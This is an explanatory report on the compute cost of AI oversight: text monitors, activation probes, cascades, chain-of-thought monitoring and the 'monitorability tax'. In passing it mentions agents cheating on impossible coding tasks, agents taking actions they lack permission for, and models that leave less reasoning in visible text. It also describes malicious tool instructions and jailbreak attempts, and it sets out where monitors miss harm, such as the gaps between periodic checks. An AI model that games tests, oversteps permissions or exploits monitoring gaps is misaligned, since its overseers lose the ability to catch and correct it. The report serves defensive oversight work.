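# The compute cost of AI oversight methods and whether it keeps them from being deployed

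## What does it cost to oversee an AI system while it runs, and how is the cost measured?

AI oversight means checking what an AI system does so that people can catch or stop harmful or unauthorized behaviour. Some of this checking happens in training and testing, before the system goes into use, but many methods check the system while it runs, which adds computation to every run. Developers pay for this computation on top of the cost of the system itself, and it is an open question whether the expense keeps some methods out of use.

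The methods fall into four families. Monitors examine a model's text, actions or activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text) and flag what looks harmful or unauthorized. Sparse autoencoders are extra networks that represent those activations with a few active features from a very large set, and people can try to interpret those features. Debate and amplification make additional model calls on hard questions. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge, while in amplification, many calls answer parts of a question and combine the results. Ensembles use several monitors to judge the same case, and resampling has the model produce several outputs for the same step. All these methods run neural networks, so the same rules can be used to calculate how much compute each one needs.

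### What a token costs

Inference is running a trained model to produce output. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of a word. Its parameters are the numbers that store what it has learned, and they stay fixed once training ends.

A dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, needs about 2N floating-point operations per token, where N is its number of parameters. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas and colleagues, 2022), Google's account of how to serve its 540-billion-parameter model PaLM, explains that the factor of two comes from one multiplication and one addition per parameter. PaLM therefore needs about 1.1 trillion operations per token, and a monitor with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

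The rule needs two corrections, both of which appear in the equations of *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025), a cost model from the research institute Epoch AI. First, mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their parameters, so only those count towards N. Second, attention, the step in which a model compares the current token with all the earlier ones, adds operations in proportion to the length of the text so far. Pope and colleagues leave attention out for large models because it is usually small, but it isn't small for long transcripts. In a dense model with 27 billion parameters, 46 layers and an attention width of 4,096, Erdil's attention term equals the 2N term at about 72,000 tokens of context. A monitor that has to read a whole day of an agent's work handles contexts in that range.

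Two tokens with the same operation count can still take very different amounts of chip time. When a model reads a prompt, all the tokens already exist, so the chip can process them together in one pass. When the model writes, each token depends on the one before, so the model has to run once per token, and for every run the chip has to fetch the parameters from memory. In the simplest case, with short texts and a single chip, Erdil gives the chip time per written token as the larger of two terms:

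$$\text{chip-seconds per token} = \max\left(\frac{p\,N}{b\,B},\ \frac{2N}{C}\right)$$

Here p is the number of bytes per parameter, b is the number of requests the chip processes together (the batch), B is the chip's memory speed in bytes per second, and C is the number of operations it performs per second. The left-hand term is the time to fetch the parameters, which is shared across the batch, and the right-hand term is the time for the arithmetic. With the peak figures Erdil lists for Nvidia's H100 chip and two bytes per parameter, the two terms are equal at a batch of about 300. At a batch of 30, each written token takes ten times as much chip time as the arithmetic alone requires, because the chip spends most of its time waiting for memory. Reading mostly avoids this wait because the chip processes a prompt's tokens together, so a single prompt of 2,000 tokens is enough to fill the batch.

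In the high-throughput configuration of Pope and colleagues, the chips ran at 76% of their peak when reading and 33% when writing, so reading a token took about half as much chip time as writing one. More recent deployments of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek show a similar or slightly wider gap. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that each eight-chip server read 52,300 tokens per second and wrote 22,300, a ratio of 2.3. On a weaker chip, LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) reports 16,500 read and 5,700 written, a ratio of 2.9.

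The gap between the cost of reading and writing is wider in list prices. *Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026), a paper on cutting the cost of AI agents, used OpenAI's May 2026 prices for GPT-5.4-mini, which were $0.75 per million tokens read and $4.50 per million written, a ratio of six. For Google's Gemini 3 Flash preview, the ratio was three. Prices reflect the seller's margins and strategy as well as chip time, so an overhead in dollars is only a rough guide to an overhead in compute.

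Caching reduces the computation needed for repeated text. While a model reads, it computes intermediate results for each token (the "keys" and "values" of attention), and the server can store them. If the next request begins with the same text, as it does whenever a conversation continues, the model loads the stored results instead of reading the text again. GPT-5.4-mini's price for cached input was a tenth of the normal price. In one day's traffic at DeepSeek, 56.3% of 608 billion input tokens came from the cache, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025). But the cache can take up a lot of memory. Pope and colleagues calculate that for a model of more than 500 billion parameters, with an older form of attention, the cache for 512 conversations of 2,048 tokens is 3 terabytes. That is three times the size of the model, and the chips have to load all of it again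 for each new token.

A cache is useful only to the model that computed it, so a monitor that is a separate model has to process the text itself at least once, although it can then keep its own cache. An activation probe, a small classifier that uses a model's activations instead of its text, doesn't need this pass because the overseen model has already computed the activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that probing every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

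### The overhead formula

Overhead is the compute spent on oversight divided by the compute of the activity overseen. If a developer runs several checks, each on some share of the activity, the general formula is

$$\text{overhead} = \frac{f_1 c_1 + f_2 c_2 + \dots + f_n c_n}{C_{\text{activity}}}$$

where f is the share of the activity that a check covers, c is what the check would cost if it covered everything, and the denominator is the cost of the activity itself. (This assumes that the cases which reach a check are of average length. Suspicious cases may well be longer.)

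The formula roughly matches the figures reported for two systems by Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The first is a cascade, in which one classifier screens all traffic and passes only suspicious cases to a second that uses more compute. The first classifier uses about a third as much compute as the second and passes on about 10% of traffic. If running the second classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade takes 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The first classifier accounts for 77% of that because it runs on all traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues report the same share. In their later system, a probe replaces the first classifier, uses almost no compute, and passes on about 5.5% of traffic. The total falls to about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of 0.43, which matches the eightfold saving they report.

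The formula also shows what happens when one monitor reads everything. Suppose that the monitor costs k times as much per token as the overseen model does when reading, that the model reads R tokens and writes W, and that writing costs it r times as much as reading. Then

$$\text{overhead} = k \cdot \frac{R + W}{R + rW}$$

If the monitor reads only what the model wrote, and the model's own reading is negligible, this reduces to k/r. A 4-billion-parameter monitor on a 27-billion-parameter model (k = 0.15) would then add 5% to 7% to the cost, given that writing costs two to three times as much per token as reading.

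In real traffic, though, models read far more than they write. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, sampled 1,000 exchanges from Anthropic's chat service Claude.ai and found an average of 19,323 tokens read and 607 written. Agents, which work through many steps with tools, also read more than they write. In *DrugTargetWorld* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that do scientific work, Claude Opus 5 read 39.4 million tokens and wrote 2.1 million over 60 episodes, a ratio of 19 to 1, and GPT-5.6 Sol's ratio was 36 to 1. With the Claude.ai averages, the same 4-billion-parameter monitor would use about 14% as much compute as the model it oversees, close to the ratio of the two models' sizes, because only having to read is little advantage when the overseen model mostly reads too.

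Caching more of the overseen model's input, but not the monitor's, raises the overhead because the overseen model becomes cheaper to run while the monitor's cost stays the same. In this example, the overhead would double to about 29% if the overseen model took 56.3% of its input from a cache, as DeepSeek's service did, and the monitor used no cache (counting cached tokens as free and r as 3).

### Why the published figures cannot be ranked

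Three figures for the cost of oversight at large developers, 20%, 16% and 23.7%, can't be compared directly because they have different denominators and are based on different definitions of oversight.

The 20% comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which puts monitoring at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". This matches the definition of overhead above and covers only the activity OpenAI monitors. At the time, that was training and evaluation runs with tools for its more capable models, and all tool use by its then unreleased model Astra. OpenAI adds that the overhead varies substantially between workloads. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, an OpenAI spokesperson tied the figure to internal research, so it is probably a poor guide to the compute needed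 to oversee ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Monitoring's share of a company's total inference compute also depends on how much of that compute is monitored. If, hypothetically, a quarter were monitored, a 20% overhead would equal 5% of the total.

The 16% figure is older than the 20% figure and is a share of a larger total. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of "total compute" in some recent product launches. Safety reasoning here is the work of one tool, a model that reads a written policy and reasons about whether some content breaks it. The post does not define total compute. If it means all inference for the launched product, including the safety reasoning, then oversight used 16 units of compute for every 84 used by everything else, an overhead of 19%. If it also includes training, the overhead on inference alone was higher.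 The 19% is a peak across launches for a single tool, while the 20% is a typical value for a whole monitoring system on internal work, so comparing them does not show whether OpenAI's oversight overhead changed.

Anthropic's 23.7% figure for the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers (two models that screen what users send and what Claude answers) is a ratio of prices rather than a measurement of chip time. Sharma and colleagues multiplied the average token counts from their 1,000 exchanges by Anthropic's public prices for the models involved, then divided the classifiers' total by the guarded model's. They assumed that fixed instructions were already in the cache. The result depends on the mix of traffic in those exchanges and on how Anthropic priced a small model relative to a large one in early 2025.

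In the successor paper, Cunningham and colleagues list a "relative compute overhead" of 3.5% for their newest system. This percentage is relative to the compute used by the previous generation of classifiers, not the compute used to run Claude. Multiplying it by 23.7% would not reliably give the overhead relative to Claude, because the baseline in the 2026 paper uses a smaller output classifier than the system behind the 23.7% figure and guards a different model.

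### Costs outside the compute bill

Of the burdens oversight imposes, delay to the user is the easiest to confuse with compute. Sharma and colleagues treat the two as separate requirements, which makes sense because a developer can often reduce one by increasing the other. Their output classifier scores an answer token by token as it streams, so the user does not have to wait for the whole answer to be checked. OpenAI sometimes runs its safety reasoning asynchronously, sending the answer while the check is still running. This removes the delay but saves no compute, and part of a bad answer may reach the user before the check finishes.

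Faster responses also take more chip time per token. In Pope and colleagues' low-latency configuration, the chips ran at 14% of their peak when generating text, compared with 33% in the configuration built for throughput. A monitor that has to respond before an agent's next action will generally need more chip time per token than the same monitor processing logs overnight.

The amount of human review depends on the number of flags, and hardly at all on the number of tokens. At a false-positive rate (the share of harmless cases that a monitor flags) of 0.1%, a million harmless exchanges produce 1,000 flags, whether the monitor is a tiny probe or a large model. For its most serious alerts, OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. One false alarm can therefore idle a large training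 run, and the 20% does not include that idle time.

When a system automatically blocks flagged content, its false positives affect users. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues gave to outside testers refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which would have made it unusable as a product however little compute it needed. The later version, with the 23.7% compute overhead, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. Much of that improvement came from better training data and new thresholds, and a single classifier's threshold can change a lot without affecting how much compute it uses.

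Engineering effort is harder to quantify. OpenAI writes that its new security standards for research required "substantial engineering work" and brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Overhead ratios include none of this work or delay, though some of it came from isolating workloads from the internet and can't be attributed to monitoring.

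The cost of storing logs depends on what they contain. A token of text takes up around four bytes, while its activations take up about 377,000 bytes in a model with 46 layers of 4,096 numbers at two bytes each. Transcripts therefore cost little to keep for later review, but keeping activations for every token would be expensive, which is a good reason to run probes while the model is running.

### Paying at every use or paying once

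All the overheads described so far recur for as long as the system runs, and they double if traffic doubles. With amortized oversight, the developer uses extra compute during training, and later uses need no more than usual. For example, OpenAI's reasoning models learn the company's safety policies in training and apply them when they answer, whereas its safety-reasoning tool has to process the policy again each time.

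By a rough calculation, safety training that replaces a monitor can soon save more compute than it uses. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) uses the standard approximation that the learning step for a token takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass. Training on a token therefore takes about 6N operations, against 2N for reading or writing it in use. Additional safety training on 1 billion tokens would use as much compute as a monitor that adds 20% to the compute for 15 billion tokens of use. DeepSeek's service wrote 168 billion tokens in the day described above, so it would write 15 billion in about two hours. The estimate for training is somewhat low, since reinforcement learning also requires the model to write many practice answers, and people may have to label examples. Even if the true figure were a hundred times higher, a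 service of that size would save as much in nine days by not running the monitor.

Amortized oversight uses far less compute at scale, but it is not an equal substitute for oversight while the system runs. When Sharma and colleagues attacked a Claude model that had only its safety training, it blocked 14% of the attempts. Adding classifiers that ran alongside the model raised that to 95%. Trained-in rules are also slow to change. OpenAI can revise the written policy behind its safety-reasoning tool faster than it can retrain a classifier. It often starts a launch with strict rules and a large compute budget for applying them, then adjusts the rules as it learns about the real risks.

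## What does it cost to have a second model read everything the first one writes?

The most direct way to oversee a model while it runs is to send its text to a second model, which scores how suspicious the text looks. The compute this takes depends on the monitor's size, how often it reads the same text, how much it writes before giving a score, and how soon the score is needed. Developers choose all of these, and depending on their choices, the overhead for the same agent can range from a few percent to several times the agent's own compute.

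### Reading once and rereading

Take an agent that works through 100 steps, each of which adds 1,000 tokens to its transcript. A monitor that reads each token once reads 100,000 tokens in total. Many monitors read the whole transcript again after every step, though, because an action may look harmful only in the light of earlier ones. Without a cache, such a monitor reads 1,000 tokens after the first step, 2,000 after the second, and so on up to 100,000 after the last:

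$$1{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 100) = 1{,}000 \times \frac{100 \times 101}{2} = 5{,}050{,}000$$

Over n steps of equal length, a monitor that rereads the whole transcript at every step reads (n + 1)/2 times as many tokens as one that reads each step once. That is about 50 times as many for an agent that takes 100 steps and about 500 times as many for one that takes 1,000. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) gives a cost formula that scales the same way. The cost of reading each message once grows in proportion to the length of the transcript, while the cost of rereading grows with the square of its length.

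To turn token counts into overheads, we also need to know how much compute the agent uses. Agents usually cache their transcripts, so the table below assumes that the agent processes each of its 100,000 tokens once. It counts only the arithmetic that depends on model size, and assumes that reading a token takes as much compute as writing one.

| What the monitor reads, without a cache | Tokens read | Overhead, monitor as large as the agent | Overhead, monitor a tenth of the size |
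|---|---|---|---|
| Each token once | 100,000 | 100% | 10% |
| The last five steps, after every step | 490,000 | 490% | 49% |
| The whole transcript, after every tenth step | 550,000 | 550% | 55% |
| The whole transcript, after every step | 5,050,000 | 5,050% | 505% |

Even a monitor a tenth of the agent's size uses five times as much compute as the agent if it rereads everything. With the same compute, a developer could run a monitor that reads each token once and is five times the agent's size.

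Attention slightly narrows the gap between rereading and reading once, because the early readings are short and need little attention compute. For a monitor with the dimensions used in the previous section (27 billion parameters, 46 layers and an attention width of 4,096), rereading takes about 44 times as much compute as reading once. All the overheads in the table are lower when measured in chip time if the agent writes most of its tokens itself, because writing a token takes two to three times as long as reading one. They hardly change if the agent mostly reads tool output.

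Caching the monitor's input avoids most of the repeated processing, as long as the developer adds new steps to the end of the transcript without changing earlier ones. A monitor that gets a newly edited summary at each step has to process the whole summary again. The cache also takes up memory while the agent waits for a tool to finish, and a developer who pays list prices still pays for cached text. If cached text costs a tenth of the normal input price, as it did for GPT-5.4-mini, rereading costs the same as 595,000 tokens at the normal price, or six times as much as reading once. But the developer pays for the agent's cached tokens on similar terms, so the overhead in dollars falls back to roughly the ratio of the two models' prices.

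The alternative is to show the monitor less. In the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, a monitor that read only the agent's current message flagged 78% of the cases in which a user's harmful request built up over a conversation, and 82% of those in which a malicious instruction came from a tool. A monitor that read the whole transcript to judge the agent's current action flagged 94% and 99.7%, respectively. Both monitors used Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B and were allowed to flag up to 10% of harmless cases, a rate that would be too high for most products.

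Those gains are large enough to make caching a better way to save compute than cutting the context. But reading everything doesn't guarantee a good monitor. When the researchers asked the same model to judge the intent of the whole conversation instead of the agent's current action, its lowest false-positive rate on the malicious tool instructions was 63%, well above the 10% limit, although it had read just as much text.

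### How large the monitor has to be

The compute a monitor uses is proportional to its size. For the average Claude.ai exchange from the previous section, if writing a token takes three times as much compute as reading one, a monitor as large as the model it oversees would add 94% to the compute. The 4-billion-parameter monitor in that example would add 14%.

Larger monitors tend to be better. When Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from five sizes of the Claude 3 Sonnet series on the same amount of data, the share of harmful cases they caught at a fixed false-positive rate rose consistently with size. But training can make up for some of the difference. The same researchers also trained classifiers built on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. These blocked more harmful attempts, added fewer refusals and cost less to run than versions of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had received only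 instructions and, in one case, 32 examples. Adding more training data, which a developer pays for once, also improved the Haiku classifiers substantially.

A separate monitor also needs its own chips, even when it has little to do. *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a paper on finding signs of tampering in models' reasoning, compared two general-purpose monitors whose parameters took up 65 to 215 gigabytes. They needed two and four additional GPUs, while the model they monitored ran on one. A large provider can share one such monitor among many copies of the model it oversees. For someone who runs a single small model, the monitor may well cost more than the model, however few tokens it reads.

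### Monitors that write before they judge

A monitor can give its verdict as a single score or write out its reasoning first. When Sharma and colleagues prompted classifiers to reason, the input classifier wrote 233 tokens on average and the output classifier wrote 250. If writing a token costs three times as much as reading one, those 483 tokens add only about 7% to the cost of the two classifiers, because the classifiers read almost 20,000 tokens per exchange. For the agent with 1,000-token steps, 250 tokens of reasoning after each step would add 75% to the monitor's cost, raising the tenth-size monitor's overhead from 10% to 17.5%.

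A large monitor that reasons at length uses far more compute. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) studied agents that sometimes take actions they have no permission for. Even at best, a monitor that wrote out its reasoning used 4 to 8 times as much compute as the agent's own turn when the agent was a dense model. For mixture-of-experts agents the figure was 41 to 64 times, probably because those agents need so little compute per token. A probe on the agent's activations needed about a billionth of the monitor's compute.

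Whether the extra writing is worth the compute depends on what the monitor is for. Pramod and colleagues tested one of their monitors on requests that built up over a conversation, both with a few sentences of reasoning and with instructions to reason step by step. Step-by-step reasoning raised the share of harmful cases it flagged only from 94.4% to 94.9%. But the share in which its first flag came at the right time, after the agent had committed to something harmful and before the harm was complete, rose from 14% to 26%. The longer reasoning would therefore have added almost nothing for a monitor that only sorts finished transcripts.

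### Blocking an action or checking it afterwards

If the agent has to wait for the monitor's approval before each action, the monitor slows every step. In *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models*, the overseen model took 4.91 seconds on average to produce an answer. The monitor that reasoned first added 1.42 seconds, and the other added 0.14. Over 100 such steps, they would add 142 and 14 seconds. The faster monitor was the one that occupied four GPUs, so we can't infer from a short delay that a monitor uses little hardware.

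The reasoning monitor in *The Agent Knew* took 33 seconds per call, while the agent's own turn took between 5.8 and 30 seconds, depending on the agent. If the monitor had to approve every turn before the agent continued, the run would take about two to seven times as long. Letting the agent continue while the monitor works would avoid this delay, but with the fastest agent, six copies of the monitor would need to run in parallel to keep the checks from falling further behind with every step.

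Checking after the run is cheapest. The monitor reads the finished transcript once, so it doesn't need to reread anything or keep a cache between steps, and the developer can process many transcripts together when chips are idle. But some harm is irreversible by then. Pramod and colleagues give the example of stolen data.

Their benchmark allows a rough estimate of how often a monitor has to check. In each harmful transcript, they marked the interval from the agent's first harmful commitment to the action that completed the harm. The median interval was ten messages when the user's request built up gradually, but only two when the instruction came from a tool. A monitor that checks every tenth message would check during a two-message interval about one time in five. Reading the transcript every tenth step cut the cost of rereading by about nine tenths in the table above, but it can also miss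 chances to intervene.

More frequent checks don't solve every timing problem. On the gradual requests, the monitor that judged the agent's current action flagged 94% of harmful cases, but only 43% at the right time, and nearly all the other flags came too early. Such a monitor stops agents during preparatory steps that do no direct harm. A developer could reasonably require approval only for irreversible actions, such as sending data out, and check the rest later, although the benchmark did not test this.

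### An early measured case

In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues described Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, estimating how much compute they would add on real traffic and testing how well they worked. Two classifiers built on Claude 3.5 Haiku guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests for chemical-weapons information. The input classifier generated only a single token to classify the input.

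After every token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the *complete* answer will be harmful, based on the part written so far. It does this with an added layer that produces a score in place of a next word. When the score passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. Each training answer had one label for the whole text, and training penalized the classifier at every position for the distance between its score and that label. Later in training, the penalty shifted towards the highest score so far, because the system cannot undo a decision to stop an answer. The classifier keeps its intermediate results from one token to the next, so it never rereads the answer, and it writes no tokens of its own.

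The input classifier accounts for about 97% of this system's 23.7% overhead. Both classifiers are the same size, but it processes far more text because the input in the average exchange was about 32 times as long as the answer. Checking the answer adds about 0.7 percentage points.

The estimate assumes that the output classifier receives whole answers, which a chip can process in one pass. A classifier that scores each token as it appears has to run once per token, much like the model writing the answer. If that triples the output classifier's chip time, the overhead rises to about 25%, so the assumption matters little here. It would matter more for a service with short prompts and long answers.

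The share of attempts blocked rose from 14% to 95% in automated tests that used kinds of attempt absent from the training data. Out of 10,000 answers to such attempts, 117 (about 1.2%) already contained harmful information when the output classifier cut them off. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or 19 extra refusals. They rose more on questions about chemistry.

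The researchers measured how much the second classifier helped on an earlier prototype. In a sample of queries from human testers, 14% of attempts succeeded against safety training alone, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with an output classifier as well. The output classifier stopped three quarters of the attempts that still succeeded with the input classifier, and at the later system's prices it would cost far less than the input classifier. But this prototype refused 44% of Claude.ai traffic, so some of the improvement must have come from blocking almost anything doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's later system, which puts a probe in front of a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, refuses 0.05% of production traffic.

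### What the overseen model writes down

Constitutional Classifiers judge the text that passes between user and model. Reasoning models also produce a chain of thought, the text they write before they answer or act, and a monitor can read that too. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, studies how much this helps. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a property of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a task. Monitorability depends on the agent as well as the monitor, because even an excellent monitor can't find information that the agent's text doesn't contain.

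OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), the summary published with the paper, describes 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Some change one thing in the model's prompt, such as adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can tell that the hint influenced the answer. Others use mathematics or physics problems with only a few possible solutions, so a correct answer reveals which theorems the model must have used. Another group uses tasks whose outcome reveals the model's behaviour. For example, a model that passes the tests for an impossible coding task must have cheated.

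The score in these evaluations is the product of two rates:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}$$

The true positive rate is the monitor's recall, and the true negative rate is the share of harmless cases it doesn't flag. Random guessing scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while 99% on both rates scores 0.98. Unlike some common measures, this score doesn't change just because one model misbehaves more often than another, so it can be used to compare models.

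Monitors did substantially better in almost every setting when they could read the agent's chain of thought. Those that read only the chain of thought did much better than those that read only the tool calls and final answer. Monitors that read everything generally did best. Longer chains of thought were also easier to monitor.

Reading the chain of thought costs less than its length suggests. Suppose a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer. A monitor that reads both reads eleven times as much text as one that reads only the answer, but the overseen model had to write all that text, and writing is slower than reading. If writing a token costs three times as much as reading one and the prompt is short, a monitor a tenth of the model's size would add 3.3% to the cost of running the model, up from 0.3% when it reads only the answer.

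That calculation assumes a small monitor that writes nothing. The standard monitor in the paper was GPT-5 Thinking at high reasoning effort, a frontier model that reasoned at length about each case. If a monitor is the same size as the agent and writes as many tokens, it doubles the compute, even before counting the tokens it reads. The main results therefore show what a monitor can find in a chain of thought when compute is not a constraint.

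Guan and colleagues also varied how much compute the monitor used. Larger monitors generally did better at overseeing GPT-5 Thinking, and monitors that could reason improved when they reasoned for longer. When the monitors oversaw OpenAI's o4-mini, extra reasoning by the monitor improved the score faster if it could read the chain of thought than if it saw only actions and answers. Giving a weak monitor more compute to oversee a strong agent therefore helps more when the agent's reasoning is visible.

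One reason for caution about these scores is that all the monitors were OpenAI models, which may find the reasoning of other OpenAI models easier to follow. The false-positive rates in some tests were also well above what a product could tolerate, although the researchers had not calibrated the monitors on ordinary traffic and expected fewer false alarms there. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later corrected a statistical problem. In tests that compare behaviour with and without a change to the prompt, the original method kept cases where the change seemed to have an effect only by chance. The new method uses some of the samples to select cases and the rest to compute the score. For each case, it runs the model 30 times with the change and 30 times without. This takes considerable compute, but the amount doesn't grow with the number of users.

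### The monitorability tax

Since longer reasoning is easier to monitor, a developer can make oversight more effective by changing the overseen model instead of the monitor. To study this, OpenAI trained a series of models whose pretraining compute spanned two orders of magnitude. Researchers then trained each model with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks, and ran it at several levels of reasoning effort. They compared how easy the models were to monitor at equal capability, which they measured as the average pass rate on three standard benchmarks.

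A small model that reasoned for longer could match a large model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. But it used more inference compute in total. OpenAI calls this extra compute a "monitorability tax". The version of *Monitoring Monitorability* listed for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML describes the same trade-off between models at a fixed capability level.

OpenAI also uses the term for a loss of capability. A developer willing to pay for more compute could let the large model reason for longer, which would improve its performance. Using that compute on the small model instead gives up some of that performance, a loss OpenAI describes as small, in exchange for a large gain in monitorability.

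The overseen model needs the extra compute because even a better monitor can't recover reasoning that isn't in the text. A large model does more computation for each token than a small one, so it can work out more internally and write down less of its reasoning. To put more of that reasoning in the text, it has to write more tokens, which takes more compute.

How large the tax is depends on the two models and on how much longer the smaller one has to reason. Suppose that a model writes 1,000 tokens for a task, and that a model a quarter of its size needs 8,000 to do equally well. The small model then uses 8,000 × ¼ = 2,000 units of compute against the large model's 1,000, a tax of 100%. If it needed only 4,000 tokens, the tax would be zero. (These are invented figures, and they count only the arithmetic for written tokens.)

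The monitor also uses more compute, which the tax doesn't include. A monitor a tenth of the large model's size would use 100 units to read 1,000 tokens and 800 units to read 8,000. Monitoring overhead would rise from 10% to 40%, and the total compute for the task from 1,100 units to 2,800. A developer who counts only the tax would considerably underestimate the total, unless the monitor is very small.

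| | Large model, brief reasoning | Small model, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Compute of the overseen model | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Compute of the monitor | 100 | 800 |
| Total | 1,100 | 2,800 |

The evidence for the trade comes from a single series of models. OpenAI trained each one only once, and the medium-sized model was clearly off the trend in monitorability, perhaps by chance. The capability benchmarks covered the same kinds of tasks as the training, so the small models might fall further behind on unfamiliar work. OpenAI also left out how long users would wait for the longer reasoning. Newer models may also write down less of their reasoning than older ones. According to *astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, chain-of-thought monitoring is substantially less effective on GPT-6 Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol.

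Follow-up questions can get more reasoning out of a model without making it reason longer on every task. After the model has answered, the developer asks something like "Did you do something sketchy?" while the original conversation is still in context, and gives the monitor the new chain of thought. In OpenAI's preliminary tests on four of its reasoning models, this generally improved monitorability, especially when the first round of reasoning had been short. Repeating the question helped further. The monitor gained less when it saw only the new answer and not the new reasoning.

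The overseen model also does this extra writing, but only in cases the developer selects. If a follow-up takes as much compute as the original task and the developer follows up on 2% of cases, it adds 2% to the compute needed to run the model, plus whatever the monitor needs to read the replies. How well this works depends on choosing the right cases, since a follow-up can't help with a case the developer didn't select.

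## How much do activation probes and staged checks save?

Activation probes and cascades both reduce how much text a separate monitor has to read. Probes reuse the activations of the model being overseen, and cascades pass only suspicious cases to the next stage. Anthropic has combined the two on traffic to its Claude models, and Google DeepMind uses probes in Gemini.

### From activations to a score

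When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability:

$$z = w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2 + \dots + w_d a_d + b, \qquad P(\text{harmful}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

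The a's are the activations, d is the length of the vector (the model's width), and training sets the weights w and the constant b. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the probe flags the text. In a toy example with three activations of 2, −1 and 0.5, weights of 0.5, 1 and 2, and a constant of −0.5, z = 1 − 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which gives a probability of 62%. With a threshold of 90%, the probe would not flag this token.

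To train a probe, a developer runs examples labelled harmful or harmless through the model, records the activations, and adjusts the probe's weights, not the model's, until the probe's scores fit the labels.

This gives one score per token, but the developer usually needs one for the whole text. A probe can average the token scores, take the highest, or use a second set of learned weights to decide how much each token counts towards the average (an attention probe). The choice greatly affects accuracy but hardly changes the compute needed.

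### What a probe costs and what it replaces

Meta's Llama-3.3-70B has 70 billion parameters and a width of 8,192. A probe on one layer needs 8,192 multiplications and about as many additions to score one token, or roughly 16,000 operations. The model needs about 140 billion operations to process the same token, so the probe adds about one operation for every 8.5 million the model performs. Even a probe on all 80 layers would need 1.3 million operations per token, less than a thousandth of a percent of the model's compute.

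*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on this model with separate language models used as monitors. It found that probes performed about as well as monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters and used about a millionth of the compute. But a monitor with 8 billion parameters that reads everything once adds only about 11% to the compute of a 70-billion-parameter model. Replacing it with a probe therefore saves about 11% of the larger model's compute, and a probe that used a tenth as much compute would not save noticeably more.

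The compute a probe saves depends on the size of the monitor it can replace. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes matched a classifier 2% of the size of the model being guarded. By that estimate, a probe saves about 2% of the model's compute, although the tasks and training differed from those of McKenzie and colleagues. Fine-tuning the model's final layer as a detector worked better, outperforming separate classifiers a quarter of the model's size. In a model with 80 equal layers, running one extra layer would add about 1.25% to the compute, which is far more than a probe uses but much less than the 25% that a separate classifier of that size would add.

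McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes to detect "high-stakes" conversations, such as those involving medical or investment advice, in which the model's output could have serious consequences. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the training examples, and the tests used six other datasets, including medical records and posts about mental health. The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen high-stakes case a higher score than a randomly chosen low-stakes one. The probes averaged more than 0.91, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

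A monitor with a good AUROC can still perform poorly at the strict thresholds that products need. With the threshold set to flag 1% of low-stakes cases, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes ones, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%. The probes' recall was substantially higher when they could flag 20% to 40% of low-stakes cases. No product could block that many harmless requests, but a first check can flag them if flagging only sends them to a second monitor.

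### The cost of a two-stage cascade

Suppose that a first check costs c₁ per case and a second costs c₂. The first runs on all N cases, for a cost of Nc₁, and passes on a share p of them, so the second costs pNc₂. Dividing the total by N gives the average cost per case:

$$\text{cost per case} = c_1 + p\,c_2$$

Compared with running the second check on everything, the cascade is cheaper by a factor of

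$$\frac{c_2}{c_1 + p\,c_2} = \frac{1}{c_1/c_2 + p}$$

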